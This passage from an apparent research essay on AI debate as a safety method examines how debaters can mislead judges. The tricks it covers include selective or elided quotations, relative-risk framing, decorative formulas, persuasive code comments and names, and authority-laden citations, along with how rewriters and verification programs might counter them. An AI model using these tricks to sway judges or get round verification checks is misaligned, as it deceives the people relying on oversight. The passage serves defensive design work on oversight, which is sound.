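With the quotations locked, the second search should normally agree with the first. It mainly catches new quotations that the rewriter creates. For example, a debater may write, without quoting anything, that the trial found a fall in infections, and the rewriter may change this to say that the report states "infections fell". The program should reject any quotation marks outside the locked text that were not in the debater's version. It does not need to decide whether the new words are a fair summary.

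The labels should be added after the rewrite so that they cannot influence it. A model that sees which quotations are verified might write "as the report confirms" before one side's quotation and "the debater claims" before the other's, so the house style would no longer be neutral. If the rewriter applied the labels itself, a debater might also persuade it to approve an invented quotation, which is much harder to do with a program that only compares strings.

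Debates with several rounds raise a further problem, because debaters quote each other as well as the source. Suppose one debater calls the evidence "simply overwhelming", and the rewriter removes the phrase. If the opponent quotes it in the next round, the judge won't find it in the earlier argument, and the opponent will appear to have invented the quotation, although it was exact.

The simplest solution would be to give the debaters the rewritten version of each round and check their quotations of each other against it. They would then argue about the words the judge has read. However, they would have to defend wording they did not choose. If the rewriter changed "suggests" to "proves", the opponent could fairly quote "proves" and attack it. Each debater would therefore need a chance to object to the rewrite of its own argument before the opponent replies.

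## How an exact quotation can mislead

When a program finds a debater's quotation in the source, it confirms that the words appear there, but not that they support the debater's claim or that they keep their meaning when read in context. A judge who sees the quotation marked in green may assume that the program checked all three.

The quotation "Infections halved", from the invented drug argument, passes the search, and on its own it supports the claim that the drug prevents infection. But the rest of that sentence in the trial report limits the result to patients who completed the course, and reports no difference among all patients assigned to it. The argument includes the restriction when it gives the counts, but omits the overall result.

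The restriction to patients who finished matters because patients may drop out for reasons connected with the drug or the infection. Suppose each group started with 2,200 patients and lost 200, and that 10 of the untreated dropouts and 30 of the treated ones became infected. Each group then had 50 infections in total, although among patients who finished there were 40 in the untreated group and 20 in the treated group.

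A complete quotation can also fail to support the claim. The debater could quote the whole sentence as evidence that the drug saves lives, but the sentence is about infections, not deaths.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) points out that a reader checking an exact quotation only has to check that it has not been taken out of context. With a paraphrase, the reader also has to check the rewording. In the paper's tests of seven question-answering systems, people took up to three times as long to verify answers that moved further from the wording of the source. Exact quotation therefore makes checking easier, but a debate judge who cannot open the source still cannot check whether a quotation has been taken out of context.

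### Lies, ellipses and emotive passages

A debater arguing about a story can quote a character's lie as if it were fact. Suppose a sailor tells the police, "I never left the ship", and admits three chapters later that he went ashore. A debater arguing that he stayed aboard can quote the first statement, and the program will verify the quotation because it matches the text.

An exact quotation from a factual source can also mislead when the author states a view in order to reject it. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Event Rules Manual* (2022), a rulebook for student competitions in the United States, calls such a view a "straw argument". A debater relies on a straw argument when they wrongly claim that the author endorses it.

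Newspapers also use genuine quotations in misleading ways. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a model for identifying "contextomized" quotations in headlines, which take a speaker's words out of context and change their meaning.

An ellipsis can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If a report says "The drug did not reduce infections", a debater might quote it as "The drug did … reduce infections". Khan and colleagues' quote tool would not verify this quotation, but a program that allows ellipses could accept it.

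Emotive passages are harder to deal with because they may be accurate, relevant and not taken out of context. Suppose a debater supports the modest claim that infection can be serious by quoting the trial report's description of one untreated patient as "found unconscious on the kitchen floor by his young daughter". The rewriter cannot tone down the quotation, even though it may also make the judge more willing to believe that the drug works, which one patient's collapse does not show.

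### Accurate copying with incomplete support

Even models with no reason to mislead often choose quotations that do not fully support their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 222 clinical questions, which a model wrote from 74 subsections of four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models from six companies read the same guideline sections for each question. They had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short word-for-word quotation to each claim.

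A program accepted a quotation if it met any of three rules:

- **Exact:** the quotation matches the cited section character for character.
- **Normalised:** the two match after the program ignores capitals, standardises quotation marks, dashes and spaces, and removes reference markers, bullets and table markup.
- **Elided:** the quotation contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around it occur in the section in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, but at least two longer ones must remain.

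The normalised rule keeps decimal points, so it would detect one missing from a dose, but it ignores capitalisation, so it would not detect a change from MW (megawatts) to mW (milliwatts).

The elided rule would accept "The drug did … reduce infections", because both pieces are long enough and occur in the right order. It could also let a debater add a word. If the report said "The drug did reduce infections", the program would accept "The drug did … not … reduce infections", because "not" is too short to be checked. This hardly affected the study, since for ten of the fourteen models at most 0.1% of quotations needed the elided rule, but a debater trained to win would have more reason to exploit it.

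A language model then judged whether the matching quotations supported every point of each claim. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Quotations that match exactly | Quotations that match under any rule | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
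| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

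Claude Opus 5 copied quotations almost perfectly, but they fully supported little more than a third of its claims. GPT-5.4 copied slightly less exactly, but its quotations fully supported about twice as large a share of its claims. Among models that copy well, the match rate is therefore a poor guide to how good the evidence is.

Most of Claude Opus 5's other claims had partial support. In one answer, it recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not mention the twelfth week. Of the 401 claims that had a matching quotation but lacked full support, 347 had a detail like this that was missing from the quotation. In another 40, the model overstated the quoted point, for example by turning "may" into "should".

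Much of the missing support was in text the models had already read. Zhang and colleagues had a language model search that text again for passages that supported the whole claim, and a program checked that each passage was genuine. The search found support for 316 of the 345 Claude Opus 5 claims it covered, which raised the share of all claims that were supported from 37.1% to 85.1%.

The models had no opponent to beat and no assigned answer to defend, so this is not evidence of deception. The instructions for the model that judged support describe a missing detail as "a coverage gap, not dishonesty". Asking for short quotations probably contributed. When the researchers asked instead for quotations that supported every point, Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Across all models, quotations became 27% longer on average.

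The gap between copying a quotation exactly and supporting a claim with it was large in every version of the experiment, but its exact size is uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with the model's verdicts on 91% and 89% of them. When Grok 4.3 replaced the original judge, the share of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims that counted as fully supported fell from 37.8% to 29.6%. In two repeats of the whole experiment with the original judge, about 43% of all claims counted as fully supported each time.

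A debate judge should therefore not treat an incomplete quotation as strong evidence of dishonesty. The study also did not test whether quotations were misleading in context. The model judging support was given only the question, the claim and the quotations, so it would probably have accepted "Infections halved" as full support for the claim that infections halved in the trial. The later search was for text that supported a claim, not for text that undermined it.

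### Poor and selective quotation in debates

Khan and colleagues' debates show how the choice of quotations can affect verdicts. In the final test, human judges made 953 decisions, of which 161 were wrong. Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for each wrong decision, and labelled everything that had contributed to it. One decision could have several labels:

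| Contributing problem | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Share of wrong consultancy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The side arguing for the correct answer chose quotations poorly | 67% | 13% |
| The correct debater did not answer the opponent properly | 26% | – |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread or overlooked something | 25% | 11% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | – | 74% |

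In debates, the correct debater often did not quote a passage in the story that clearly established the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Debaters also wasted space by repeating quotations from earlier rounds. No wrong debate verdict was attributed to unverified quotations from the correct side, so a stricter text search would not have helped with the most common problem.

Khan and colleagues examined only wrong verdicts, so they did not measure how often poor quotations appeared in debates that the judge got right. The 67% therefore does not mean that better quotations would have corrected two-thirds of the errors. Newer debaters may also be better at choosing evidence.

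Consultants defending the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and left out those that would have disproved it. When judges asked for contrary evidence, they often did not get it, and could not tell whether the consultant was honest and had none or was dishonest and hiding it.

### An opponent who quotes the missing text

An opponent with access to the source can supply what a selective quotation leaves out. Menick and colleagues suggest using adversarial models this way to expose cherry-picked evidence, but they do not expect it to solve the problem completely. In the drug debate, the opponent could quote "we found no difference among all patients assigned to it", giving the judge verified words from both halves of the sentence.

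The reply uses up part of the opponent's limited space. The misleading quotation is two words long, while the answer needs ten quoted words and probably an explanation of why dropouts matter. A debater could use several short misleading quotations and leave the opponent no room for its own case.

To reply, the opponent must also notice the missing text and have a chance to use it. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote at the same time in each round, so nobody could answer a misleading quotation in the last round. One solution would be a short final reply that may only quote text near the disputed passage.

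Adding rounds may not help much. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, model judges did best after one or two, and weaker judges became less accurate as debates went on. The researchers suspect better quotations from the correct side would reduce this decline.

Some omissions leave the opponent nothing useful to quote. If a story never explains why a character left town, no single line proves that a debater has invented the reason. The opponent can say the evidence is missing, but a judge without the story can't check this.

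### Surrounding text shown automatically

The program that verifies a quotation knows where it occurs, so it could show the surrounding text without waiting for an objection. How much to show depends on the kind of distortion:

| Misleading quotation | Whole sentence | Whole paragraph | Reply from an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Infections halved" | Exposes the omission | Exposes the omission | Works if the opponent quotes the overall result |
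| "I never left the ship" | Does not help | Does not help, because the sailor admits the lie chapters later | Works if the opponent quotes the admission |
| "The drug did … reduce infections" | Restores "not" | Restores "not" | Works if the opponent quotes "not" |
| "found unconscious on the kitchen floor by his young daughter" | Does not help | May add more emotive detail | Can add the infection rates for both groups |

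Showing the whole sentence exposes two of the four distortions even if the opponent doesn't point them out. The main drawback is extra reading, since "Infections halved" grows from two words to eighteen. In an experiment with a hidden story, showing the whole sentence also reveals text that neither debater chose to show, which could raise accuracy independently of the debate.

Debaters could also exploit automatic context. If the added text did not count towards their word limit, they could quote a dull phrase to make the program add the emotive sentence after it. Counting the added text would prevent this, but it would also penalise honest debaters whose evidence happens to be in long sentences.

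The program also has to find the occurrence the debater means. "Infections halved" might appear in a summary without the restriction and again in the results with it. A program that stopped at the first match would show the judge the less informative passage. The program could instead show every occurrence of a rare phrase, but the debater would have to give the location of a common one.

### Evidence cards

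Competitive student debaters in the United States read from "cards", a long-established format that shows quotations in context. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) collects more than 3.5 million digital cards. A card usually has a full citation, a long extract from the source and a one-sentence summary called a tag. Underlining, bold type or boxes mark the parts of the extract that matter most to the argument, and highlighting marks the words the speaker reads aloud.

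*Cut and Formatted Evidence Card*, a policy of the US speech and debate league NCFCA, requires an evidence card to include the exact excerpt, a complete citation and the surrounding text up to a reasonable boundary, such as the start and end of the paragraph. NCFCA also requires enough context to check that the card is faithful to the author's intent, and lets opponents and judges ask to see the evidence.

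The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) bans ellipses inside a quotation unless they appear in the original. A speaker may skip words when reading aloud, but the skipped words must remain on the card and the speaker must mark where the reading begins and ends.

An AI debate could use the same layout. The judge would see the paragraph from the trial report with "Infections halved" highlighted and the rest of the sentence next to it. The rewriter could put the tag into house style, since the tag is the debater's own summary, and leave the citation and extract unchanged.

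The tag needs that treatment because it is openly partisan. According to Roush and colleagues, debaters often write the tag first and then look for evidence that fits it. A rewriter can make the tag less emphatic but cannot undo a selective search for evidence.

The documents in the collection average 5,270 characters, so a judge who read six full cards would typically read more text than there is in the average story from Michael and colleagues' experiment. Limiting each card to one paragraph would reduce the reading, but it would omit any qualification elsewhere in the source, such as the sailor's later admission.

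Highlighting can mislead in the same way as an ellipsis. A speaker could highlight "The drug did" and "reduce infections" but skip the "not" between them. The full sentence would still be on the card, but a judge who only listened or skimmed the highlighted words would get the opposite meaning. A program could reduce this risk by requiring each highlighted passage to be a complete sentence.

Cards have not ended misrepresentation in student debate. The 3NR's *How to Never Clip Cards* (2014), an article on a debate-coaching site, calls it a major issue in high school and college competitions. "Clipping" means claiming to have read all the marked text while skipping parts of it. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Debate Evidence Guide* tells judges to stop the round when a team makes a formal protest about evidence, and to vote against the offender if the complaint is justified or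 against the accuser if it is not. This rule discourages frivolous complaints, but it may also deter a debater who has noticed a real distortion but is not sure of proving it.

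## How numbers, formulas, code and citations can persuade unfairly

A number, like a quotation, can mislead by what it leaves out. Numbers, formulas, code and citations can also impress a judge who cannot evaluate them. One remedy is to convert each to a canonical form, one fixed way of writing equivalent content, before the judge reads it. Debaters then no longer choose the presentation, and both sides follow the same rule. However, every canonical form discards something that an honest debater might need.

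### Relative and absolute risk

In the invented drug trial, 2% of untreated patients and 1% of treated patients who completed the course became infected. A debater can describe that result in at least four ways:

| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | (2% − 1%) / 2% | 50% lower risk |
| Absolute reduction | 2% − 1% | 1 percentage point lower risk |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / 0.01 | 100 patients treated to prevent one infection |
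| Chance of staying well | 100% minus each risk | up from 98% to 99% |

All four are correct. A debater arguing for the drug will probably choose the first, and an opponent the second or the fourth.

*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* tested two of these descriptions on general practitioners, using the same percentages. The doctors had to imagine being a 55-year-old woman. When the medication was described as lowering the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease over ten years by 50%, 90 of 132 doctors (68%) said they would take it. When it was described as raising the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 25 of 136 (18%) said they would.

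The two questions differed in information as well as wording, because only "from 98% to 99%" reveals the starting risk. "50% lower" could describe many changes, and *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* points out that a fall from 10% to 5% is also a 50% reduction. Some of the doctors may have assumed a starting risk much higher than 2%, so part of the gap probably comes from missing information.

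According to *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, systematic reviews have found that people think a treatment works better, and choose it more often, when they read a relative reduction instead of an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* describes the same preference among clinicians deciding whether to prescribe a drug. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the real example of breast cancer screening, which can be described as reducing "the risk of dying by 25%" or as saving one woman in 1,000. Both are true if deaths fall from four to three per 1,000.

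The number needed to treat is not a safe replacement. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* cites several studies in which patients understood it poorly, and warns that the measure may make a treatment seem more effective.

A canonical form for such results could always give the counts, both percentages and both kinds of reduction:

> Infections: 40 of 2,000 untreated patients (2%) and 20 of 2,000 treated patients (1%). Absolute reduction: 1 percentage point. Relative reduction: 50%.

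The relative figure belongs there because it can be more useful than the absolute one. *A methodological survey* notes that relative effects are, on average, more consistent than absolute ones. If the drug also halves infections among patients with a 20% risk, it prevents ten infections per hundred patients, which readers can't work out from "1 percentage point" alone.

This form takes more space than "50%", and it needs data that a debater may not have. If a source reports only a relative reduction, as some do, the rewriter should state that the starting risk is missing, because estimating it would add evidence to the debate. The debater can also still choose which patients to count, so using this form would not reveal the overall result that was left out of the drug argument.

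### Needless precision

A debater could write that the drug cut infections by "50.00%". The two extra digits suggest that the trial measured the effect to within a hundredth of a percentage point, which it did not. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. For a ratio of two risks, a standard approximation starts from the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

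√(1/20 − 1/2000 + 1/40 − 1/2000) ≈ 0.27

The treated group's risk is half the untreated group's. The interval around that ratio runs from e^(ln 0.5 − 1.96 × 0.27) to e^(ln 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.27), or about 0.29 to 0.85, so the reduction in risk could plausibly be from 15% to 71%.

Extra digits probably make a figure look more carefully measured than it is. No debate experiment appears to have tested whether they sway a judge, so this is a weaker reason to intervene than the evidence on relative risk.

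A program could round the percentages that it can recalculate from the counts, and print the interval beside them. Readers could still recover the lost digits from the exact counts, which answers the usual objection that rounding can weaken a claim. The rule should not apply to other numbers, such as p-values.

A judge might also take the interval "15% to 71%" as a full account of the uncertainty, although it covers only chance variation, not the effect of dropouts.

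### Formulas that add nothing

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) describes an experiment in which 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees each rated the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Nothing in either abstract corresponded to the equation.

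Participants rated the research from 0 to 100. On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the other one, but the effect varied with the participants' training:

| Area of degree | Participants | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

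The overall effect is small, about a fifth of the standard deviation in participants' rating differences. There were too few medical graduates to tell whether the equation impressed them. The added sentence also contained the words "mathematical model", which may have caused part of the effect independently of the symbols. Participants rated the quality of research, not whether a claim was true.

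The result still matters for debate because the judge is usually less expert than the debaters. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training find it hard to criticise meaningless mathematics, although the experiment did not test that explanation. The effect was no weaker among people who had read more than 100 research reports than among those who had read between 10 and 100.

The evidence on chemical formulas is weaker. KVNF (2014), a public radio station, reported an experiment by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink in which 57 people read about a hypothetical drug. The half who also saw its chemical formula expected the drug to work for two hours longer than the others did. Tal and Wansink had also found that a simple bar chart made people more likely to believe a drug worked, even though the chart only repeated numbers from the text.

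In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen tried four times to replicate the chart experiments, with 623 people in total. The text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand the numbers slightly better, so when a chart does persuade, it may do so by informing.

FORRT's replication database entry, *Blinded with science*, lists one failed replication of the original study. That replication did not test the chemical formula, which Dragicevic and Jansen left out because they were interested in charts. But 57 people is a small sample, and Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* reports that journals had retracted several of Wansink's other papers for problems such as unreliable data. They had not retracted this one when the article appeared. Eriksson's experiment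 is therefore the better reason to worry about decorative formulas.

A debater can also make a relevant formula look more impressive than it needs to be. This version of the drug calculation uses logarithms and an exponential to divide one number by another:

1 − exp(ln(20/2000) − ln(40/2000)) = 0.5

Putting the formula in canonical form would simplify it to 1 − (20/2000)/(40/2000) = 0.5 and add a plain reading, "the treated group's infection rate was half the untreated group's". An algebra system can confirm that the original and simplified formulas are equivalent.

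Simplifying formulas can remove steps that an argument needs. Statisticians use logarithms of risk ratios to calculate confidence intervals, so a debater needs them to explain how the range from 15% to 71% was calculated. In a proof, the intermediate lines are the argument, and a program that reduced each line to its simplest form could leave only "0 = 0".

Simplification also doesn't help with an equation like Eriksson's, which is unrelated to the claim. The system could require each formula to have defined symbols and a stated result that a later sentence uses, and could mark any formula that fails. A debater could pass this check by adding a sentence that mentions the result without depending on it. Deleting irrelevant formulas would require a model to decide what is relevant, which is close to judging the debate.

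### Comments, names and unused code

In the line `decisive_proof = p_value < 0.05 # settles the question`, the invented debater used a variable name and a comment to persuade the judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such text affects language models that judge code.

They took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per problem, and removed all the existing comments. Six models read each problem and program and decided whether the program was correct. The researchers then changed the program's appearance without changing what it did. In one version they put the comment "correct code" at the top. In another they replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and in a third they added comments that misdescribed the task. These are the results for Python:

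| Judge | Wrong programs accepted: no changes | With "correct code" | With random names | Correct programs accepted: no changes | With misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% | 84.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 79.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% | 64.2% | 48.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% | 49.0% | 24.5% |

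A two-word comment made LLaMA 3.1 70B accept more than twice as many wrong programs. It also made every judge accept more of the correct programs. Half the programs were correct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 70B had been rejecting too many of these, so their overall accuracy rose slightly. The comment mainly makes a judge more likely to accept a program, which in a debate favours the side defending the code.

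Comments implying that an expert wrote the program had small and inconsistent effects. Comments such as "I'm new to coding" usually made judges harsher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 64.2% of the correct Python programs without such a comment and 53.2% with one.

Deleting comments would leave some persuasive devices in place. Moon and colleagues also added functions that the program never used. When they added six to each wrong Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 55% of the programs, up from 36.5%. The extra functions made the programs more than twice as long, so the judge may have been responding to length rather than apparent sophistication.

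Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding helped only a little. With that prompt, the "correct code" comment still raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 30.3% to 37.0%. The prompt also made the judge reject many more correct programs, with or without the comment.

These judges all date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool. There was also no opposing debater to point out that a comment proves nothing. But Moon and colleagues used simple, fixed devices, and a trained debater could tailor its comments to a particular judge. They did not test names chosen to support a conclusion, such as `decisive_proof`, so we can only guess at their effect.

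A canonical form for code would delete comments and unused functions, apply standard spacing and rename variables. The example would become `result_1 = p_value < 0.05`. A program can do most of this from the syntax tree and then run both versions on the same inputs to look for differences.

Renaming is the hardest part to get right. The random names in the experiment carried no argument, yet they made all four judges in the table accept more wrong Python programs. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made the judge harsher, while random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and longer names had a stronger effect. Perhaps no set of names leaves a judge's standards unchanged. Short descriptive names from a trusted model seem best, but that model might misunderstand the code and give a variable a misleading name.

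Names and comments also carry honest information. `p_value` tells the judge what the program is comparing, and a system that renamed it `x` would make the line harder to follow. Consider this comment:

`limit = 0.05 # fixed before the trial began`

If the researchers had chosen the limit after seeing the results, the comparison would mean much less. The code itself doesn't show when they chose it. The system could move such a comment into the prose as a claim by the debater instead of deleting it, so that the rewriter can put it in house style and the opponent can dispute it. "Settles the question" would likewise become "the argument is that this result settles the question".

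Text that a program prints is harder to handle, because deleting it would change what the program does. For example, a debater could write `print("Drug proven to work")`. The system could replace the message with a label in the judge's copy and keep the original program for any tests.

The system should convert the code before the debate begins, so that the debaters and the judge all use the same names.

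### Citations as authority

A citation can make a claim sound established, even if the source does not exist. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes test questions built on this problem, such as one about what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer states plainly that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." to support the claim that the phone dies.

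Several studies have found that model judges respond to such cues. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between pairs of labelled responses. Both models favoured responses labelled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model, then an unknown source. They also favoured responses labelled as new over those labelled as old, and their explanations did not properly acknowledge the labels. The labels described the responses rather than the sources they cited, but it is reasonable to guess that a famous institution or a recent year in a citation has a similar effect.

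The size of the effect depends on the cue. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) measured how several kinds of cue shifted model judges' scores on nine datasets, in two conditions. In the condition with the larger shifts, authority cues moved scores about twice as far as prestige cues and about half as far as majority-opinion cues. In the other condition, the direction of the shifts varied between datasets, so an appeal to authority may not always help a debater.

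A canonical citation could replace the author, journal and institution with a neutral identifier, some facts about the study and the result of a check. "A landmark trial" would become:

> Source 1 is a report of a trial in which 4,000 patients completed the course. The program check confirmed that the document exists and contains the quoted words. The model check found that the report supports the claim only for patients who completed the course.

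The form separates the two checks because the program's result deserves more trust than the model's. The source's reputation may influence the checking model too, so the model should receive the passage without the author's or publisher's name. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates citations in reports by AI research agents. To reduce such biases, it limits its model evaluators to specific factual criteria and has people review their work.

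Judges can treat the check result as authoritative, as they did the labels on quotations in Khan and his co-authors' experiment. If a judge trusts "model check: supports the claim" in this way, a mistake by the checker could decide the debate.

Hiding the source also removes information that a sensible judge would use. A report from a drug regulator and an anonymous blog post would both appear as numbered sources, although the regulator has probably checked its figures more carefully. The judge might also miss that the drug's manufacturer paid for a trial, that a journal has retracted the paper, or that five citations all rely on the same data. The identifier should include facts like these where the system can find them. If newer evidence could have changed the answer, the identifier should also include the publication year, even though the year may influence the judge unfairly.

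### Persuasive devices in debates about detective stories

In most of these experiments, people or models judged a single text, with no opponent to object. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive devices still work when an opponent can reply.

The debates were about four short detective stories, including one in which a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. Each spoke three times, first recounting the facts, then arguing its case, then replying to the other. The judges read only the debate.

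The researchers made one ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's arguments and replies to use one of four devices:

- **Anchoring:** the debater makes one fact from the opening its reference point and keeps weighing later evidence against it.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical language.
- **Verbosity:** the debater adds a second supporting reason, with its own facts and explanation.
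- **Fallacies:** the debater uses a faulty form of reasoning, such as presenting only two possibilities when there are more.

Each device appeared on each side of each story in two versions, which made 64 altered debates. There were also four ordinary debates. The final analysis included 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they identified the real culprit.

Overall, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The shift did not depend on that side being right, because the researchers gave the devices to both sides equally. The estimates for each device were similar:

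| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect by itself, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one. The study therefore supports the claim that such devices work as a group, but not a claim about any single device, such as jargon or anchoring.

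Judges chose side A, which always spoke first, in 70.8% of ordinary debates, 66.9% of debates where it used a device, and 49.7% of debates where side B used one. The overall figure of 8.6 points is half the gap between the last two percentages, which assumes that a device helps both sides about equally. Compared with ordinary debates, though, the devices seem to have helped side B a great deal and side A not at all. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so the 70.8% could easily be several points too high.

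Liu and colleagues also kept an altered debate only if the device moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using it and moved none away. Their result therefore applies to devices that had already worked on a model, not to typical ones. Training a debater would select devices in a similar way, because training reinforces whatever wins debates.

No rewriter took part in this study, so how much a neutral rewrite would help has to be inferred from how the researchers constructed each device:

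| Device | What a rewriter could probably remove | What would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Technical words for ordinary facts | Technical terms inside quotations, formulas and code |
| Anchoring | Repeated reminders of the opening fact, if the house style merges repetition | The choice of opening fact and the claim that it outweighs the other evidence |
| Verbosity | Padding around the reasons | The second reason and its facts |
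| Fallacies | Loaded descriptions that assume the conclusion | The faulty reasoning itself |

Jargon is the easiest of the four to rewrite, but a debater could move it into exempted spans, for example by quoting the most technical sentence in a source. Debaters could also use exempted numbers for anchoring. If a debater opens with "50% lower risk" and repeats it in every round, a rewriter that passes numbers through unchanged will keep every repetition. A canonical form would at least put the absolute reduction next to the figure.

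Rewriting would remove almost none of the verbosity, because in this experiment verbosity meant more evidence, which a faithful rewriter has to keep. Limiting the number of reasons would control it better. Rewriting would also leave fallacies in place, although a judge might spot one such as "either the witness lied or the defendant is guilty" more easily in plain prose.

Helping judges notice the devices might reduce their effect. The 30% of judges who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But judges who had already decided against a side may have been more likely to call it biased. Nearly half the judges of ordinary debates also reported bias, so a general warning could make judges suspicious of honest arguments.

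Speaking order may matter more than any of these devices. Judges chose the first speaker in about 61% of all debates. They were right in 63% of debates when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. The debates covered four stories, so some of that difference could come from the stories themselves. A rewriter cannot change who speaks first, but a debate system can run each debate in both orders and compare the verdicts.

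## Deciding what to exempt and how much

A debate system needs a policy on which text the rewriter may not change. There are four main candidates:

- No exemption: the rewriter restates everything, including numbers, code and quotations.
- Debater marking: the rewriter leaves alone whatever the debater puts between special tags.
- Program verification: a program looks for exact content and tests it, for example by searching the source for a quotation or recalculating a formula. The rewriter leaves alone only what passes.
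- Canonical conversion: a program finds the same content but converts it to a fixed form before the judge reads it.

The table puts the invented drug argument through each policy, assuming that the rewriter makes no mistakes and the debater knows the policy.

| Policy | What the judge would read |
|---|---|
| No exemption | The argument is that the drug prevents infection. Among patients who completed the course, 40 of 2,000 untreated and 20 of 2,000 treated patients became infected (p = 0.009). The infection rate was half as high in the treated group. The analysis code tests whether the p-value is below 0.05. A trial report states that infections fell by half. |
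| Debater marking | The evidence that this drug prevents infection is simply overwhelming. Among patients who completed the course, 40 of 2,000 untreated and 20 of 2,000 treated patients became infected (p = 0.009). That is a reduction of 1 − (20/2000)/(40/2000) = 0.5. The analysis code leaves no room for doubt: `decisive_proof = p_value < 0.05 # settles the question`. And a landmark trial confirms it: "Infections halved". |
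| Program verification | The argument is that the drug prevents infection. Among patients who completed the course, 40 of 2,000 untreated and 20 of 2,000 treated patients became infected (p = 0.009). The reduction is 1 − (20/2000)/(40/2000) = 0.5. The analysis code contains the line `decisive_proof = p_value < 0.05 # settles the question`. A trial report includes the words "Infections halved" (verified). |
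| Canonical conversion | The argument is that the drug prevents infection. Among patients who completed the course, 40 of 2,000 untreated patients (2%) and 20 of 2,000 treated patients (1%) became infected (p = 0.009). Absolute reduction: 1 percentage point. Relative reduction: 50%. The analysis code contains the line `result_1 = p_value < 0.05`. A trial report includes the sentence "Infections halved among patients who completed the course; we found no difference among all patients assigned to it." |

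With no exemption, the rewritten text reads well and contains no salesmanship, but the judge loses the quotation, which was the only text that a program had matched against the report. A real rewriter might do worse and damage the formula or misstate the p-value.

With debater marking, the debater can mark the whole argument, so the judge reads the original word for word. Program verification removes the slogans from the prose but leaves `decisive_proof` and the comment, since both are valid code.

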